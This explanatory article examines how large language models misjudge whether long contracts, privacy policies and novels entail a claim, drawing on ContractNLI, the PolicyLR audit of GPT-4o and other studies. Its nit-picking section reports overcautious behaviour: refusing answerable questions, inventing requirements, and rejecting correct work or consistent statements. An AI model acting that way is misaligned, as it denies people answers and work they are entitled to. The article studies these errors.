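# How large language models misjudge what a long document entails

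## What it means for a document to entail a claim

Natural language inference, also known as recognising textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether a claim follows from a document. Large language models perform it whenever someone asks them whether a contract allows subcontracting or whether a privacy policy permits the sale of location data. The research literature calls the document the premise and the claim the hypothesis.

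A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which one party promises to keep another party's information secret. An invented one might contain this clause:

> 2. The Recipient shall not disclose the Confidential Information to any person except its employees. Within thirty days after this Agreement ends, the Recipient shall return or destroy all copies of the Confidential Information.

The clause supports some claims, rules out others and leaves many open.

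| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Recipient must not hold a copy a year after the Agreement ends. | Entailment | The Recipient has thirty days to return or destroy every copy. |
| The Recipient may show the Confidential Information to an outside accountant. | Contradiction | An outside accountant is not an employee, and the clause bars disclosure to anyone else. |
| The Recipient may develop similar information on its own. | Not mentioned | The clause deals only with disclosure and copies. |

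A document entails a claim if it supports the claim, and contradicts the claim if it rules it out. If it does neither, the label is "not mentioned", which some datasets call neutral. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) similarly describes a contract as supporting a claim, conflicting with it, or doing neither. If a model answers only "no", the reader can't tell whether the document contradicts the claim or leaves it unsettled. This can mislead someone signing a contract, because a contract that forbids copying puts them in a different position from one that doesn't mention copying.

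### The ordinary and the strict standard

These definitions leave open how strongly the text must support the claim. The usual standard comes from *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006), which presented the first shared benchmark for the task, a set of short news texts paired with claims. Under this standard, a text entails a claim when someone who reads the text would typically conclude that the claim is "most likely true". The standard assumes that the reader understands the language in the usual way and has common background knowledge.

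Formal semantics uses a stricter standard, under which a document entails a claim only if the claim cannot be false when the document is true, with no added assumptions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) expresses this in terms of possible worlds, requiring the claim to hold in every possible world where all the sentences of the text hold.

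One item in that 2005 benchmark gets a different label under each of the two standards. The text describes a gunfight at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed seven people, among them Cardinal Posadas Ocampo, and the claim is that the cardinal died in 1993. The annotators marked the claim as entailed. Under the strict standard the right label is "not mentioned" because, as Dagan and colleagues accepted, the cardinal could in theory have been badly wounded in the shooting and have died some months later, in 1994. To reach the claim, a reader has to add a bridging assumption, which is an unstated premise, in this case that the victims died at the time of the shooting or soon after. The annotators' choice was deliberate, since the organisers had already told them, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), to accept inferences that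 were "very probable (but not completely certain)".

Most readers would likewise conclude from the invented clause, which bans disclosure to anyone except employees, that the Recipient may disclose the information to employees. Strictly, the clause only bans disclosure to everyone else and doesn't grant that permission.

Implicature and presupposition are related to entailment but distinct from it. An implicature is a suggestion that readers pick up although the words do not guarantee it, as when "most of the passengers survived" leads them to conclude that some passengers died. A presupposition is something that a sentence and its denial both take for granted. For example, "the Recipient returned the prototype" and "the Recipient did not return the prototype" both presuppose that there was a prototype. Whether an implicature can also count as an entailment depends on the standard used. Korman,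 Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), count the passenger example as a textual entailment because a typical reader would draw the conclusion, though they note that the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived.

Both standards have problems. Under the strict one, as Korman and colleagues point out, an inconsistent text entails every claim, which is awkward for a long contract in which two clauses conflict. The strict standard also excludes conclusions that nobody would dispute, such as inferring "there are Algerians in France" from "there are Algerians in Paris", unless the text is supplemented with the fact that Paris is in France.

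The ordinary standard draws the opposite complaint. *Stress-Testing* uses the phrase "entailment by democracy" for entailment defined by what people happen to judge, and describes it as reasonable for studying everyday language but no basis for deciding whether an inference is correct. Korman and colleagues use a raffle to show that high probability is not enough. Someone who reads that John entered a million-ticket raffle would infer that John most probably lost, but the text does not establish who won. They instead ask whether a typical reader would be justified in inferring the claim itself. The answer depends on the group of readers, since a chemist can properly draw conclusions from a chemical name that other people cannot. On this view, a contract could entail a claim for a lawyer and leave it open for a consumer.

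NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for a later round of the benchmark run by the US standards institute, allows background knowledge to be combined with the text but rules out claims that follow from that knowledge alone. This rule matters for language models because they have been trained on many contracts. A model may have learned that non-disclosure agreements usually let the recipient develop similar information independently, but it should not conclude that a particular agreement gives this permission when the text does not.

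People applying the ordinary standard do not always agree, even when the text is only a sentence or two. In the 2005 benchmark, two judges gave the same answer for roughly 80% of the pairs. The organisers discarded the rest, and one of them then removed a further 13% of the original pairs as possibly controversial, leaving about two thirds. The remaining pairs were fairly clear cases, but nobody removes the unclear cases from a contract under review.

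### From a sentence to a document

The texts in that first benchmark were mostly one sentence long. Bruno and Roth (2022) compared text lengths in several later datasets, including *LawngNLI*, their own dataset of US court opinions. They measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The median was 63 tokens in ANLI, a widely used general benchmark, about 2,000 in a dataset of contracts, and about 3,700 in the full set of court opinions. Documents that people use at work can be much longer. In the collection used in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), the legal documents average 54 pages and the longest has 382.

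Length matters mainly because the evidence that settles a question often lies in several places. Koreeda and Manning (2021), whose *ContractNLI* is the source of the contracts just mentioned, found that the evidence was discontinuous in 28% of the contract-claim pairs they examined, with the pieces sometimes pages apart. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test built on long professional documents, 72.6% of the questions draw on more than one page. The pieces may also have to be taken in a certain order. *Post-Training Agents* gives the example of a table row qualified by a footnote, where the row alone yields the wrong answer.

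Later text can also change what earlier text supports. Suppose that the invented agreement continues, ten pages on:

> 14. Notwithstanding clause 2, the Recipient may keep one archival copy for as long as the law requires.

Clause 2 alone entails that the Recipient must not hold a copy a year after the Agreement ends, but the whole agreement does not entail this. Logicians use the term nonmonotonicity for cases like this, where adding text removes an entailment. Korman and colleagues illustrate it with the children's book *The Giving Tree*, where "And the tree was happy" is followed by "But not really". In classical logic, extra premises never cancel a conclusion. A strict reader therefore has to work out that clause 14 changes the meaning of clause 2 before asking what the two entail together.

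Contracts often contain such qualifications. Koreeda and Manning found that in 12% of pairs, an exception reversed a general rule in the same sentence or list item. In another 7%, the rule and exception were in separate places. Separated exceptions appeared in 44% of the contracts. A definition can have the same effect as an exception. If clause 1 of the invented agreement defined "employees" to include professional advisers, the claim about the outside accountant would change from contradicted to entailed, at least for a reader who accepts that an exception to a ban is a permission.

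"Not mentioned" also becomes a common answer. In the early benchmark, annotators wrote or chose each claim with a particular text in view. Lawyers who review contracts instead use a checklist to look for the same points in every contract of a given type, so Koreeda and Manning test one fixed set of claims against all their contracts. Many contracts do not address a given point. XL-DocBench likewise includes 218 questions, about one in seven, that the document does not answer. "Not mentioned" is also harder to establish than entailment, because one passage may be enough to show that a document entails a claim, whereas "not mentioned" is right only if no passage settles the matter.

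### Whole documents and retrieved passages

The simpler of the two common ways to give a model a long document is to supply all of it along with the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with full contracts in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, and the language models they tested answered roughly four in five questions correctly. Five years earlier, this was often impossible because BERT, the model family Koreeda and Manning used, could read only 512 tokens at a time, and 86% of their contracts were longer than that.

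The alternative is retrieval, in which software cuts the document into segments, typically paragraphs, and scores each one for similarity to the claim. It does this either by counting shared words, with more weight for rare ones, or by comparing numerical representations of meaning. The model receives only the highest-scoring segments. Bruno and Roth kept the five paragraphs that scored highest on BM25, a word-matching measure, and *PolicyLR* (2024), a system for analysing privacy policies, uses the top five or ten segments.

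Retrieval can help by removing much of the irrelevant text. With the five-paragraph filter, Bruno and Roth's models did nearly as well on long court opinions as on short extracts. But the model can't use anything the filter drops. In the 2011 challenge, a search engine picked the 100 sentences closest to each claim from a set of news articles, and NIST estimated that this step lost about 20% of the entailing sentences. Search tools have improved since then, but similarity to the claim is still an imperfect guide to relevance. For example, a definition of "employees" in clause 1 decides whether the document entails a claim about an outside accountant, though the two share hardly any words. *A Survey of Long-Document Retrieval in the PLM and LLM Era* (2025) therefore also counts headings, citations and links between versions toward a passage's relevance.

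### The ContractNLI dataset

Much of the evidence on contracts comes from ContractNLI, a set of 607 non-disclosure agreements that Koreeda and Manning gathered from search engines and from company filings with the US securities regulator. They split these into 423 for training, 61 for development and 123 for testing. The average training contract has 2,254 tokens.

Every contract is checked against the same 17 claims, which the researchers wrote after comparing agreements and then had paralegals review. Several concern what counts as confidential, such as whether it may include information shared verbally. Others concern whether the receiving party may share information with employees or third parties, make copies, reverse engineer products, develop or acquire similar information, or keep some material after the return date. The rest cover matters such as notice when a court compels disclosure,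 the poaching of staff, and obligations that continue after the agreement ends.

With 123 contracts and 17 claims, the test set holds 2,091 judgments.

| Reference label | Judgments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 968 | 46% |
| Contradiction | 220 | 11% |
| Not mentioned | 903 | 43% |

A reference label, or gold label, is the answer that human annotators chose as correct. Here, two online workers helped label most of the contracts, and a researcher in computational linguistics made the final decisions. The labels are therefore consistent, but they depend heavily on one person's reading.

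It is not entirely clear which standard that reading followed. *HARDEN* (2026), a method for making existing test cases harder, tells models to infer conservatively on ContractNLI and presents this as the dataset's own rule. An example from Koreeda and Manning partly supports this. They hold that a contract allowing access "only to its Representatives" entails permission to share with employees, but not with third parties such as consultants unless the contract also defines representatives to include outside advisers. Counting employees as representatives is itself a bridging assumption, and the annotation also treats an exception to a ban as a permission. This looks like a cautious form of the ordinary standard, noticeably looser than the strict one.

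Scores reported for ContractNLI are not always comparable. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tests, recasts the dataset as short excerpts with two labels, supported or not. That version tests whether a model can judge a relevant passage without requiring it to find the passage in a contract.

### Counting the errors

A false rejection occurs when a model answers that the document does not support a claim and the reference label is entailment. A false acceptance is the reverse: the model answers that the document supports the claim, and the reference label is contradiction or not mentioned. Together with the correct acceptances, these give three standard measures:

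precision = correct acceptances / (correct acceptances + false acceptances)

recall = correct acceptances / (correct acceptances + false rejections)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's acceptances that are correct. Recall is the share of the truly supported claims that the model accepts. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. Suppose a model accepts 900 claims on the ContractNLI test set, and 850 of them are among the set's 968 entailments. It has made 50 false acceptances and 118 false rejections, so its precision is 94.4%, its recall 87.8% and its F1 91.0%. Requiring more explicit support usually raises precision and lowers recall.

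A model could label all 220 contradictions "not mentioned" without changing its precision or recall on entailment, although its overall accuracy would fall. Koreeda and Manning therefore report a separate F1 for contradiction.

The figures also do not show why a model went wrong. Finding out requires going back to the document for each wrong answer, as in an audit of 280 wrong answers on terms of service. Three failures matter most. Nit-picking is wrongly rejecting a claim because of a literal or trivial gap that a competent reader would bridge, for example by refusing to conclude from clause 2 that employees may see the information. Under the strict standard, that refusal would be correct. An overlooked cue is a passage, definition, exception or cross-reference that decides the question but that the model did not use, as when a model answers from clause 2 and ignores clause 14. An erroneous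 inference is a conclusion that the model draws from text it did read but that the text does not justify, for example that a duty to return copies gives the other party a right to search the Recipient's offices.

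## An audit of 280 wrong answers on terms of service

In August 2024 Ashish Hooda and four colleagues released *PolicyLR*, a system that turns a privacy policy into a long table of statements, each marked true or false, which software can use to compare two policies or check one against a law. While testing the system, the researchers audited 280 wrong answers from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the scores are out of date. The audit is still useful because the researchers looked for the causes of the errors and published enough counts for others to extend the analysis.

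### How the system answers a question

The statements come from an existing classification of privacy practices. One combination of its categories, for example, produces a statement that the service keeps location data indefinitely for legal purposes. The system tests each statement in four steps:

1. Software cuts the policy into segments of 300 tokens.
2. It retrieves the five or ten segments closest in meaning to the statement, and adds the segments before and after each one in case a cut fell in the middle of a relevant passage.
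3. The model reads this selection and answers yes or no to the question "According to the Privacy Policy P, is the following statement True?"
4. The model lists the numbers of the segments it relied on, as evidence.

The question refers to P as the policy, but P contains only the selected segments. A model that finds nothing relevant in them can't tell whether the policy leaves the point unsettled or the search missed the passage.

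### The test set

To compare the system with human judgement, the researchers replaced the generated statements with claims from the website ToS;DR ("Terms of Service; Didn't Read"). Volunteers there link passages in terms of service and privacy policies to claims from a fixed list, such as the claim that a service tracks its users on other websites. A moderator then approves or declines each link. The researchers' copy of the data contained 13,179 approved pairings of 246 claims with 1,074 documents.

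They drew 1,300 of these pairings at random as positive pairs, for which the right answer is yes. Negative pairs took more work because the volunteers record only what a document supports. The researchers found 11 pairs of opposites in the list of claims. In *Did I really agree to that?*, Soneji, Hoesing and colleagues (2026) give the example of "data is sold" and "data is not sold". If the moderators had approved one claim for a document, the researchers assumed that the opposite claim was false for that document, which gave them 1,222 negative pairs. Soneji, Hoesing and colleagues also warn that nobody designed these labels for strict classification and that some overlap in meaning.

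The two groups total 2,522 pairs. Elsewhere, Hooda and colleagues give the total as 2,656 and as 1,522, but GPT-4o's published scores match group sizes of 1,300 and 1,222.

The moderators seem to apply a loose form of the ordinary standard. For the claim that a service is only available to users over a certain age, ToS;DR lists an approved passage from the search engine Presearch, which requires users to be "of legal age to form a binding contract" but gives no number. The moderators also approved a passage in which the health site Healthline asks people under 17 not to use the site without an adult's supervision, although this request doesn't make the site unavailable to anyone. At least one approved passage, from NordVPN, is irrelevant to the claim because it concerns amendments to the company's privacy policy. The label is still correct, since a sentence among the declined entries bars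 minors from the service.

### GPT-4o's scores

With ten segments per claim, GPT-4o gave these answers:

| Type of pair | Answered yes | Answered no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (the document supports the claim) | 1,096 | 204 | 1,300 |
| Negative (the document supports the opposite) | 76 | 1,146 | 1,222 |

The 204 are false rejections and the 76 are false acceptances. The standard measures follow:

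precision = 1,096 / (1,096 + 76) = 0.94

recall = 1,096 / (1,096 + 204) = 0.84

F1 = 0.89

GPT-4o therefore rejected about 16% of the claims it should have accepted and accepted about 6% of those it should have rejected. The high precision partly reflects the nearly even mix of positive and negative pairs. If documents supported only one in ten of the claims users asked about, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.60.

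### Missing context

The researchers could check one cause of error directly. Each positive pair comes with the passage on which the moderators based their approval, so the researchers looked for that passage in the text the model received. It was missing in 95 of the 204 false rejections, and they attributed these errors to insufficient context.

This count leaves out the pairs in which the passage was absent and the model still answered correctly. The researchers give the missing figure in another part of their paper, where they report that retrieval found the moderators' passage for 1,056 of the 1,300 positive pairs. They did not combine the two numbers. The error rates below are a new calculation from their counts:

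| Moderators' passage | Positive pairs | False rejections | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 1,056 | 109 | 10% |
| Not retrieved | 244 | 95 | 39% |

GPT-4o was nearly four times as likely to reject a supported claim when it did not have the passage, but it still accepted 149 of those 244 claims. One likely reason is that policies state the same rule more than once. For example, the older Zoom terms quoted in SWGfL's safeguarding guide *Video Conferencing* exclude people under 16 in several sentences, any of which would support the claim about age. The model may also have guessed from its general knowledge of such policies, which would give the right answer for a bad reason. The published counts can't separate these explanations.

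Better retrieval would not have prevented all 95 errors either. If GPT-4o had received the passage in all 244 cases and made errors at the 10% rate, it would still have rejected about 25 of the claims. Perfect retrieval would then have prevented about 70 of the 204 false rejections and raised recall from 84% to about 90%. The real gain might have been smaller, since a passage that a similarity search misses probably expresses the point less directly and is harder to interpret. But irrelevant passages like the one from NordVPN add noise to the comparison and probably make retrieval look less important than it was.

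### Reasoning errors and wrong labels

In the other 109 false rejections, the model had the moderators' passage and still answered no. The researchers give examples of two further causes of error, faulty reasoning by the model and a wrong label on the website. They do not count either, so readers cannot tell how many of the 109 were the model's fault.

Their example of faulty reasoning is GPT-4o's answer to the claim about age. The model noted that the provider may end a user's access without warning if it believes the user is underage, but rejected the claim because this "does not set a specific age limit". The researchers call the reasoning "too nit-picky" and say it lacks common sense. The claim requires only "a certain age", and a rule about underage users makes little sense unless there is a minimum age. A strict reader could still defend the answer for a different reason: the provider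 reserves the right to remove underage users but doesn't promise to do so.

This example may also involve a missed passage. GPT-4o's paraphrase closely matches a sentence in the Zoom documents that SWGfL quotes, and those documents also explicitly set a minimum age of 16. The researchers do not name the service, and other companies may use similar wording. But if the document was Zoom's, the model either did not receive the sentence with the age limit or failed to use it.

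In the example of a wrong label, the moderators had approved the claim that a service's cookies contain no information that would personally identify the user. GPT-4o rejected it because the policy describes the data from performance cookies as anonymous but gives no similar assurance for security or strictly necessary cookies. The researchers read the policy and agreed with the rejection, but the answer still counts as one of the 204 false rejections.

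In both examples GPT-4o refused to go beyond the literal text. It was right to do so for the cookies, because the policy distinguishes between types of cookie, so an assurance about one type may not apply to the rest. The refusal was nit-picking in the age example, because nothing in the quoted provision similarly suggests that the service welcomes underage users. The model's insistence on more explicit support is therefore not enough to distinguish nit-picking from careful reading.

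Wrong labels may account for a considerable share of the errors. In a separate test, Hooda and colleagues used the system to check policies against requirements of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. On one of the two datasets, which contained 115 policies, they attributed most of the mistakes about data retention to wrong labels. They also left out a rule on the right of access, on which the system had an F1 of only 0.51, after several of the rule's labels appeared to be incorrect. This may have been justified, but they removed a poor result on their own judgement. An audit of wrong answers also can't find pairs in which the model and the moderators made the same mistake.

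The GDPR test also shows how much a score depends on how strictly a requirement is read. One requirement was that users should be able to modify or delete their data. The researchers first treated a policy as compliant if it let users edit their data, delete it or deactivate their account. They then required all three options.

| Reading of the requirement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At least one option | 0.86 | 0.98 |
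| All three options | 0.94 | 0.42 |

The model's findings about each policy and the human labels were the same in both rows. Recall fell by more than half because the researchers changed what counted as meeting the requirement.

### Five segments or ten

The researchers ran the ToS;DR test with five models, giving each model five segments per claim and then ten. Four of them were versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, whose names include their size in billions of parameters.

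| Model | Precision, 5 segments | Precision, 10 segments | Recall, 5 segments | Recall, 10 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

*PolicyLR* describes this as a trade-off in which more segments improve recall and fewer improve precision. It suggests that a short selection can leave out relevant text, while a long one is harder for a model to handle. With more segments, recall rises for every model, but precision falls only for some. It falls by five points for Llama 3 8B and by one or two for the Gemma models, does not fall for Llama 3 70B, and rises slightly for GPT-4o.

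Approximate error counts, worked out from the rounded scores, show the difference more clearly. For GPT-4o, the additional segments cut false rejections from about 310 to 204, while false acceptances stayed at about 75. For Llama 3 8B, false rejections fell from about 310 to about 120, but false acceptances rose from about 160 to nearly 280. The small model seems to have become more likely to accept any claim when it had more text in which to find apparent support. The two models with the highest precision did better with ten segments than with five. The researchers did not publish results for larger selections or for whole policies, so it is unclear where the improvement would stop.

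### The cited evidence

The system asks the model to cite segments so that a person can check the answer. The researchers tested these citations on the 1,056 positive pairs for which retrieval had found the moderators' passage. The model cited two of the ten segments on average, and its citations included the passage in 854 cases, or 81%.

A citation that leaves out the moderators' passage may still be right, because another part of the policy may support the claim equally well. The model answered 947 of these 1,056 pairs correctly, so in at least 93 cases it reached the right answer without citing the moderators' passage. The 81% also excludes pairs in which retrieval had already failed. Across all 1,300 supported claims, the citations led to the moderators' passage about two thirds of the time. A model can also cite the right sentence and misread it, as GPT-4o may have done with the provision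 on underage users.

### Claims that the policy never mentions

The audit provides less evidence about false acceptances. The researchers looked for missing context only among the positive pairs, and neither of their two examples from the audit is a false acceptance. They give one from the GDPR test, where Llama 3 70B assessed the policy of the shopping site Alibaba.com. The claim was that users can delete their account but the company may keep some of their data. Under the policy, the company deletes or anonymises personal data once it no longer has a legitimate business need for it. The model concluded that users can request deletion, although the policy doesn't mention deletion requests. The researchers describe such errors as uncommon and expect more capable models to make fewer.

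The ToS;DR test can't confirm this, because its negative pairs include no claims that the policy leaves open. For every negative pair, the moderators had approved a passage supporting the opposite claim, so if retrieval worked, the model had text supporting the answer "no". The Alibaba.com policy contains no such passage about requests from users, so the model had to recognise that a related provision was not enough. A person who checks a policy against a fixed list of concerns can expect it not to mention many of them, as in ContractNLI. GPT-4o's false acceptance rate of 6% is a poor guide to how it would handle those cases.

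Even for contradicted claims, the 6% is based on a small sample, since the 11 pairs of opposites contain at most 22 of the site's 246 claims. Some of the negative labels may also be wrong, because a document can support both halves of a pair. If a company promises not to sell personal data but several pages later makes an exception for the sale of the business, a volunteer could find a passage to support either claim.

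## Nit-picking: rejecting a claim the document supports

A rejection counts as nit-picking only if the model had the supporting passage, took it into account, and still rejected the claim because of a gap that a competent reader would fill in. Whether a competent reader would fill it in depends on the kind of document and the standard of entailment.

Some other rejections look like nit-picking but are not. A rejection is justified strictness if the gap between the claim and the document is real, as it was for the website cookies in the audit of GPT-4o. If the model did not receive or use the deciding passage, it has overlooked a cue, even if its stated reason sounds pedantic.

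A model may also be unsure. Answering "cannot tell" expresses doubt without asserting that the support is missing, but a yes-or-no test forces the model to turn that doubt into a "no". Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, measured this kind of caution with 3,395 multiple-choice questions on South Korean fire-safety law. Each question requires two linked provisions, and one option is always that the question can't be answered. When GPT-4o had both provisions, it chose that option 13.4% of the time and a wrong answer only 1.3% of the time. The researchers attribute this to overly conservative safety training. But the model answered only with a number, so we can't tell whether it was unsure or objected to a trivial gap.

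### Three claims about one clause

The claims below concern clause 2 of the invented non-disclosure agreement, which limits disclosure to employees and sets a deadline for returning or destroying copies. Each claim requires the reader to infer more than the one before it.

| Claim | What the reader must add | Is rejecting it nit-picking? |
|---|---|---|
| The Recipient has 30 days after the Agreement ends to give back or destroy every copy. | Nothing beyond the meaning of the words | Yes, under either standard |
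| The Recipient may show the Confidential Information to its employees. | An exception to a ban is a permission | Yes under the ordinary standard, no under the strict one |
| The Recipient's employees must keep the Confidential Information secret. | The Recipient's duty also binds its employees | No, under either standard |

The first claim is a paraphrase, so a model could reject it only by objecting that "give back" doesn't mean "return". The second relies on an unstated assumption, but few readers would dispute it, because the exception for employees would have no purpose if they couldn't see the information.

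A careful model should answer "not mentioned" to the third claim, though a hurried reader might accept it. The clause imposes a duty only on the Recipient. Drafters who want to bind employees usually add a sentence requiring the Recipient to get a written promise from them. An employee's leak might put the Recipient in breach even though the employee broke no promise.

A practical way to judge a rejection is therefore to write out the missing assumption and ask whether a competent reader of such documents would dispute it.

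### Demanding exact wording

One possible cause of nit-picking is that the model looks for a sentence that matches the claim and treats a paraphrase or an implication as insufficient. Most of the evidence for this is single examples, but one experiment bears on it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models a paragraph from a US court opinion or legal brief, together with the page it cites, and asked whether that page supports the point being made. A second version of the prompt told the models to check that any quoted words appear on the page, and not to describe something as expressly stated unless the page contains those words or a close paraphrase.

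With a new prompt that emphasized wording, all fourteen model configurations rejected more of the valid citations, by 1 to 25 percentage points. The prompt also included a warning against accepting a page merely because it is on the right topic, and an example of a wrong page, so the emphasis on wording may explain only part of the increase.

### Treating "not stated" as "false"

A model can also treat a document's silence as a denial. This causes a false rejection when the document implies a claim without stating it and the model concludes that the claim is wrong. If the document leaves the claim open, labeling it "contradiction" instead of "not mentioned" is still an error, but not a false rejection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that oversee other models' work. Some of these overseers rejected correct work because they treated "not proven" as "wrong".

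### Adding requirements

A model may replace the claim with a stricter one and then correctly find that the document does not support the stricter version. GPT-4o did this when it required a specific age limit, although the claim mentioned only "a certain age".

The most detailed evidence comes from software. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether small Python programs met written requirements. They used more than 700 tasks from three public collections, and each task had a correct program and a faulty one. When asked for only a yes or no, the models rejected between 25% and 75% of the correct programs, depending on the model and the collection.

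In other versions of the test, the models also had to explain their answers. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrongful rejections by their main reason:

| Main reason given | Share |
|---|---|
| The program's logic is wrong | 48.2% |
| The program fails a requirement that the text does not contain | 14.1% |
| The program is wrong at a boundary, such as using "less than" for "at most" | 13.2% |
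| The model misread the requirement | 11.7% |
| All other reasons | 12.8% |

Only the invented requirements clearly fit the definition of nit-picking used here. Complaints about style or speed, which people might also call nit-picking, were rare. In the largest group, the models asserted a fault that did not exist rather than demanding too much of the program, and they often gave no example of an input that would make it fail.

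A wrongful rejection is harder to defend as a stricter reading in this study than in tests on contracts, because running a program usually settles whether it works. Jin and Chen do acknowledge that some requirements allow more than one interpretation. The habit of adding requirements probably carries over to documents, since GPT-4o's answer about the age limit has the same form. The study's percentages do not apply to documents, because a short program has many places where a reviewer can imagine a bug, and a privacy policy has no close equivalent to a faulty calculation.

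Something similar can happen when a model grades answers. In another part of their study, Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o answer real questions from the public about fire-safety rules. GPT-4o then graded each answer by comparing it with the official reply from South Korea's National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers also graded the answers.

| | Researchers accepted | Researchers rejected |
|---|---|---|
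| Judge accepted | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge rejected | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The researchers report the 10.8% as the rate of false negatives, but it is a share of all the answers. The researchers accepted 72% of the answers, and the judge rejected 15% of those (10.8 / 72). It accepted only about 3% of the answers the researchers rejected (0.9 / 28).

In one disputed case, someone asked whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could go without fire detectors. The official reply was that an exemption for places with outside airflow might apply, and that the local fire station should advise on the details. GPT-4o's answer listed eight exemptions, including that one. The researchers accepted the answer and suggest that the judge penalised it for omitting the advice to consult the fire station. There is some case for the judge's verdict, since most of the listed exemptions have nothing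 to do with an open ramp. The judge's instructions also required an answer to be "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", which encourages a strict comparison.

This result is less informative about long documents than the code study, because the judge saw only the question, the official reply and the answer, not the regulations. An answer can differ from a short official reply and still agree with the law, but the judge had no way to check this. The closest parallel in a long document is a model that compares a claim with one prominent clause and treats any difference as an error.

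### Inflating minor discrepancies

A model that checks a claim thoroughly has more chances to find something wrong with it. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a study of misinformation detection, found that models trained to reason at length check a news item in more steps than other models and tend to call it fake if any one step counts against it.

Even when each check is quite accurate, errors can add up quickly if one objection is enough to reject a claim. Suppose that each check has a 3% chance of turning a harmless difference into an objection, and that the checks are independent. The chance of at least one objection in n checks is then 1 − 0.97ⁿ, or 9% for three checks and 26% for ten. Long documents may make this worse, because they contain more details with which a claim can seem to clash.

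### PRELUDE: invented backstories and real novels

In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied such clashes in fiction. They had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o invent backstories for characters in 13 novels. Four annotators who knew the books well then labelled 795 statements from these backstories, 434 as consistent with the novel and 361 as contradicting it. In 88% of cases, the decision required evidence from more than one part of the book.

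"Consistent" is a weaker label than entailment, since a backstory can be consistent with a novel that never mentions its events. One statement about Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, is that he entered the University of Bologna at age 12. The novel doesn't mention this, but the annotators accepted it because it fits the character. They rejected a statement that Faria studied an Indian medical text in Goa, partly because he never shows any medical expertise in the novel. An omission can be evidence against a claim if the event would have left some trace in the story, so a model can't avoid over-rejection simply by ignoring what a book leaves out.

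The researchers tested eight models, first without any text from the novel, so that the models had to rely on memory, and then with 40 retrieved passages of 500 tokens each. They calculated a separate F1 for each label. The human scores come from three other readers, who judged a sample of 100 statements.

| | Consistent, no text | Consistent, with passages | Contradictory, no text | Contradictory, with passages |
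|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.2 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 61.2 | 45.8 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4 | 48.9 | 61.1 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.4 | 53.7 | 68.9 | 67.8 |
| Humans | – | 79.5 | – | 83.9 |

The two human scores average 81.7. The best model average was 65.1, from Gemini 2.5 Pro without any text. When the models were given the passages, F1 on consistent statements fell for all eight, while F1 on contradictory statements rose for all except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

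It is possible to work out approximate error counts from these scores. With only two labels, the F1 for each is 2C / (2C + E), where C is the number of correct answers with that label and E is the total number of errors. The two values of C and E must add up to 795, so the two scores determine all three. The results are easier to interpret than F1:

| Model | Consistent statements rejected, no text | Consistent statements rejected, with passages | Contradictory statements accepted, no text | Contradictory statements accepted, with passages |
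|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 62% | 53% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 47% | 64% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 65% | 34% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 60% | 16% | 12% |

When given the passages, DeepSeek-R1 rejected nearly two thirds of the backstories that the annotators considered consistent. Yu and colleagues attribute the rise in rejections to "hypercritical reasoning" about minor or debatable inconsistencies. They do not count how often this happened, and 40 passages can easily omit the scene that would resolve an apparent conflict.

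The main example, which involves both problems, concerns Murong Bo, a character in Louis Cha's *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils* whose family hopes to restore a fallen dynasty. In the backstory, his dying mother gives him a jade pendant with the dynasty's emblem and tells him that his clan can't coexist with the ruling house. The model objected that the mother's role "has no textual basis" and that the family's mission passes from father to son. It treated the lack of an explicit mention as a contradiction and a general pattern as a rule without exceptions. It also overlooked a cue in the novel. A flashback shows the mother training her son harshly to become a future monarch, but the model did not recognise that the scene was about Murong Bo.

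#### Right answers for wrong reasons

A model that rejects too many claims can also be right by accident. One backstory from *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* says that the warrior Taishi Ci rescued Wu Anguo, a gate captain at Beihai, and received a famous book on strategy from him. The annotators rejected it because the novel portrays both men as fighters, not strategists. The model also rejected it, but because Wu Anguo appears only at the battle of Hulao Pass and so, it reasoned, could not have held a post at Beihai. In fact, he was fighting there for the forces of Beihai.

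Yu and colleagues checked the explanations of six systems by hand on the 100 statements that people had also judged. The systems gave the right answer 63% to 69% of the time, but gave it with a valid reason only 43% to 51% of the time. People gave the right answer 82% of the time, and gave it with a valid reason 79% of the time. The higher F1 on contradictory statements therefore probably overstates how much the retrieved passages improved the models' understanding, because a model that rejects almost every statement will reject most contradictory ones, whether or not its reasons are valid.

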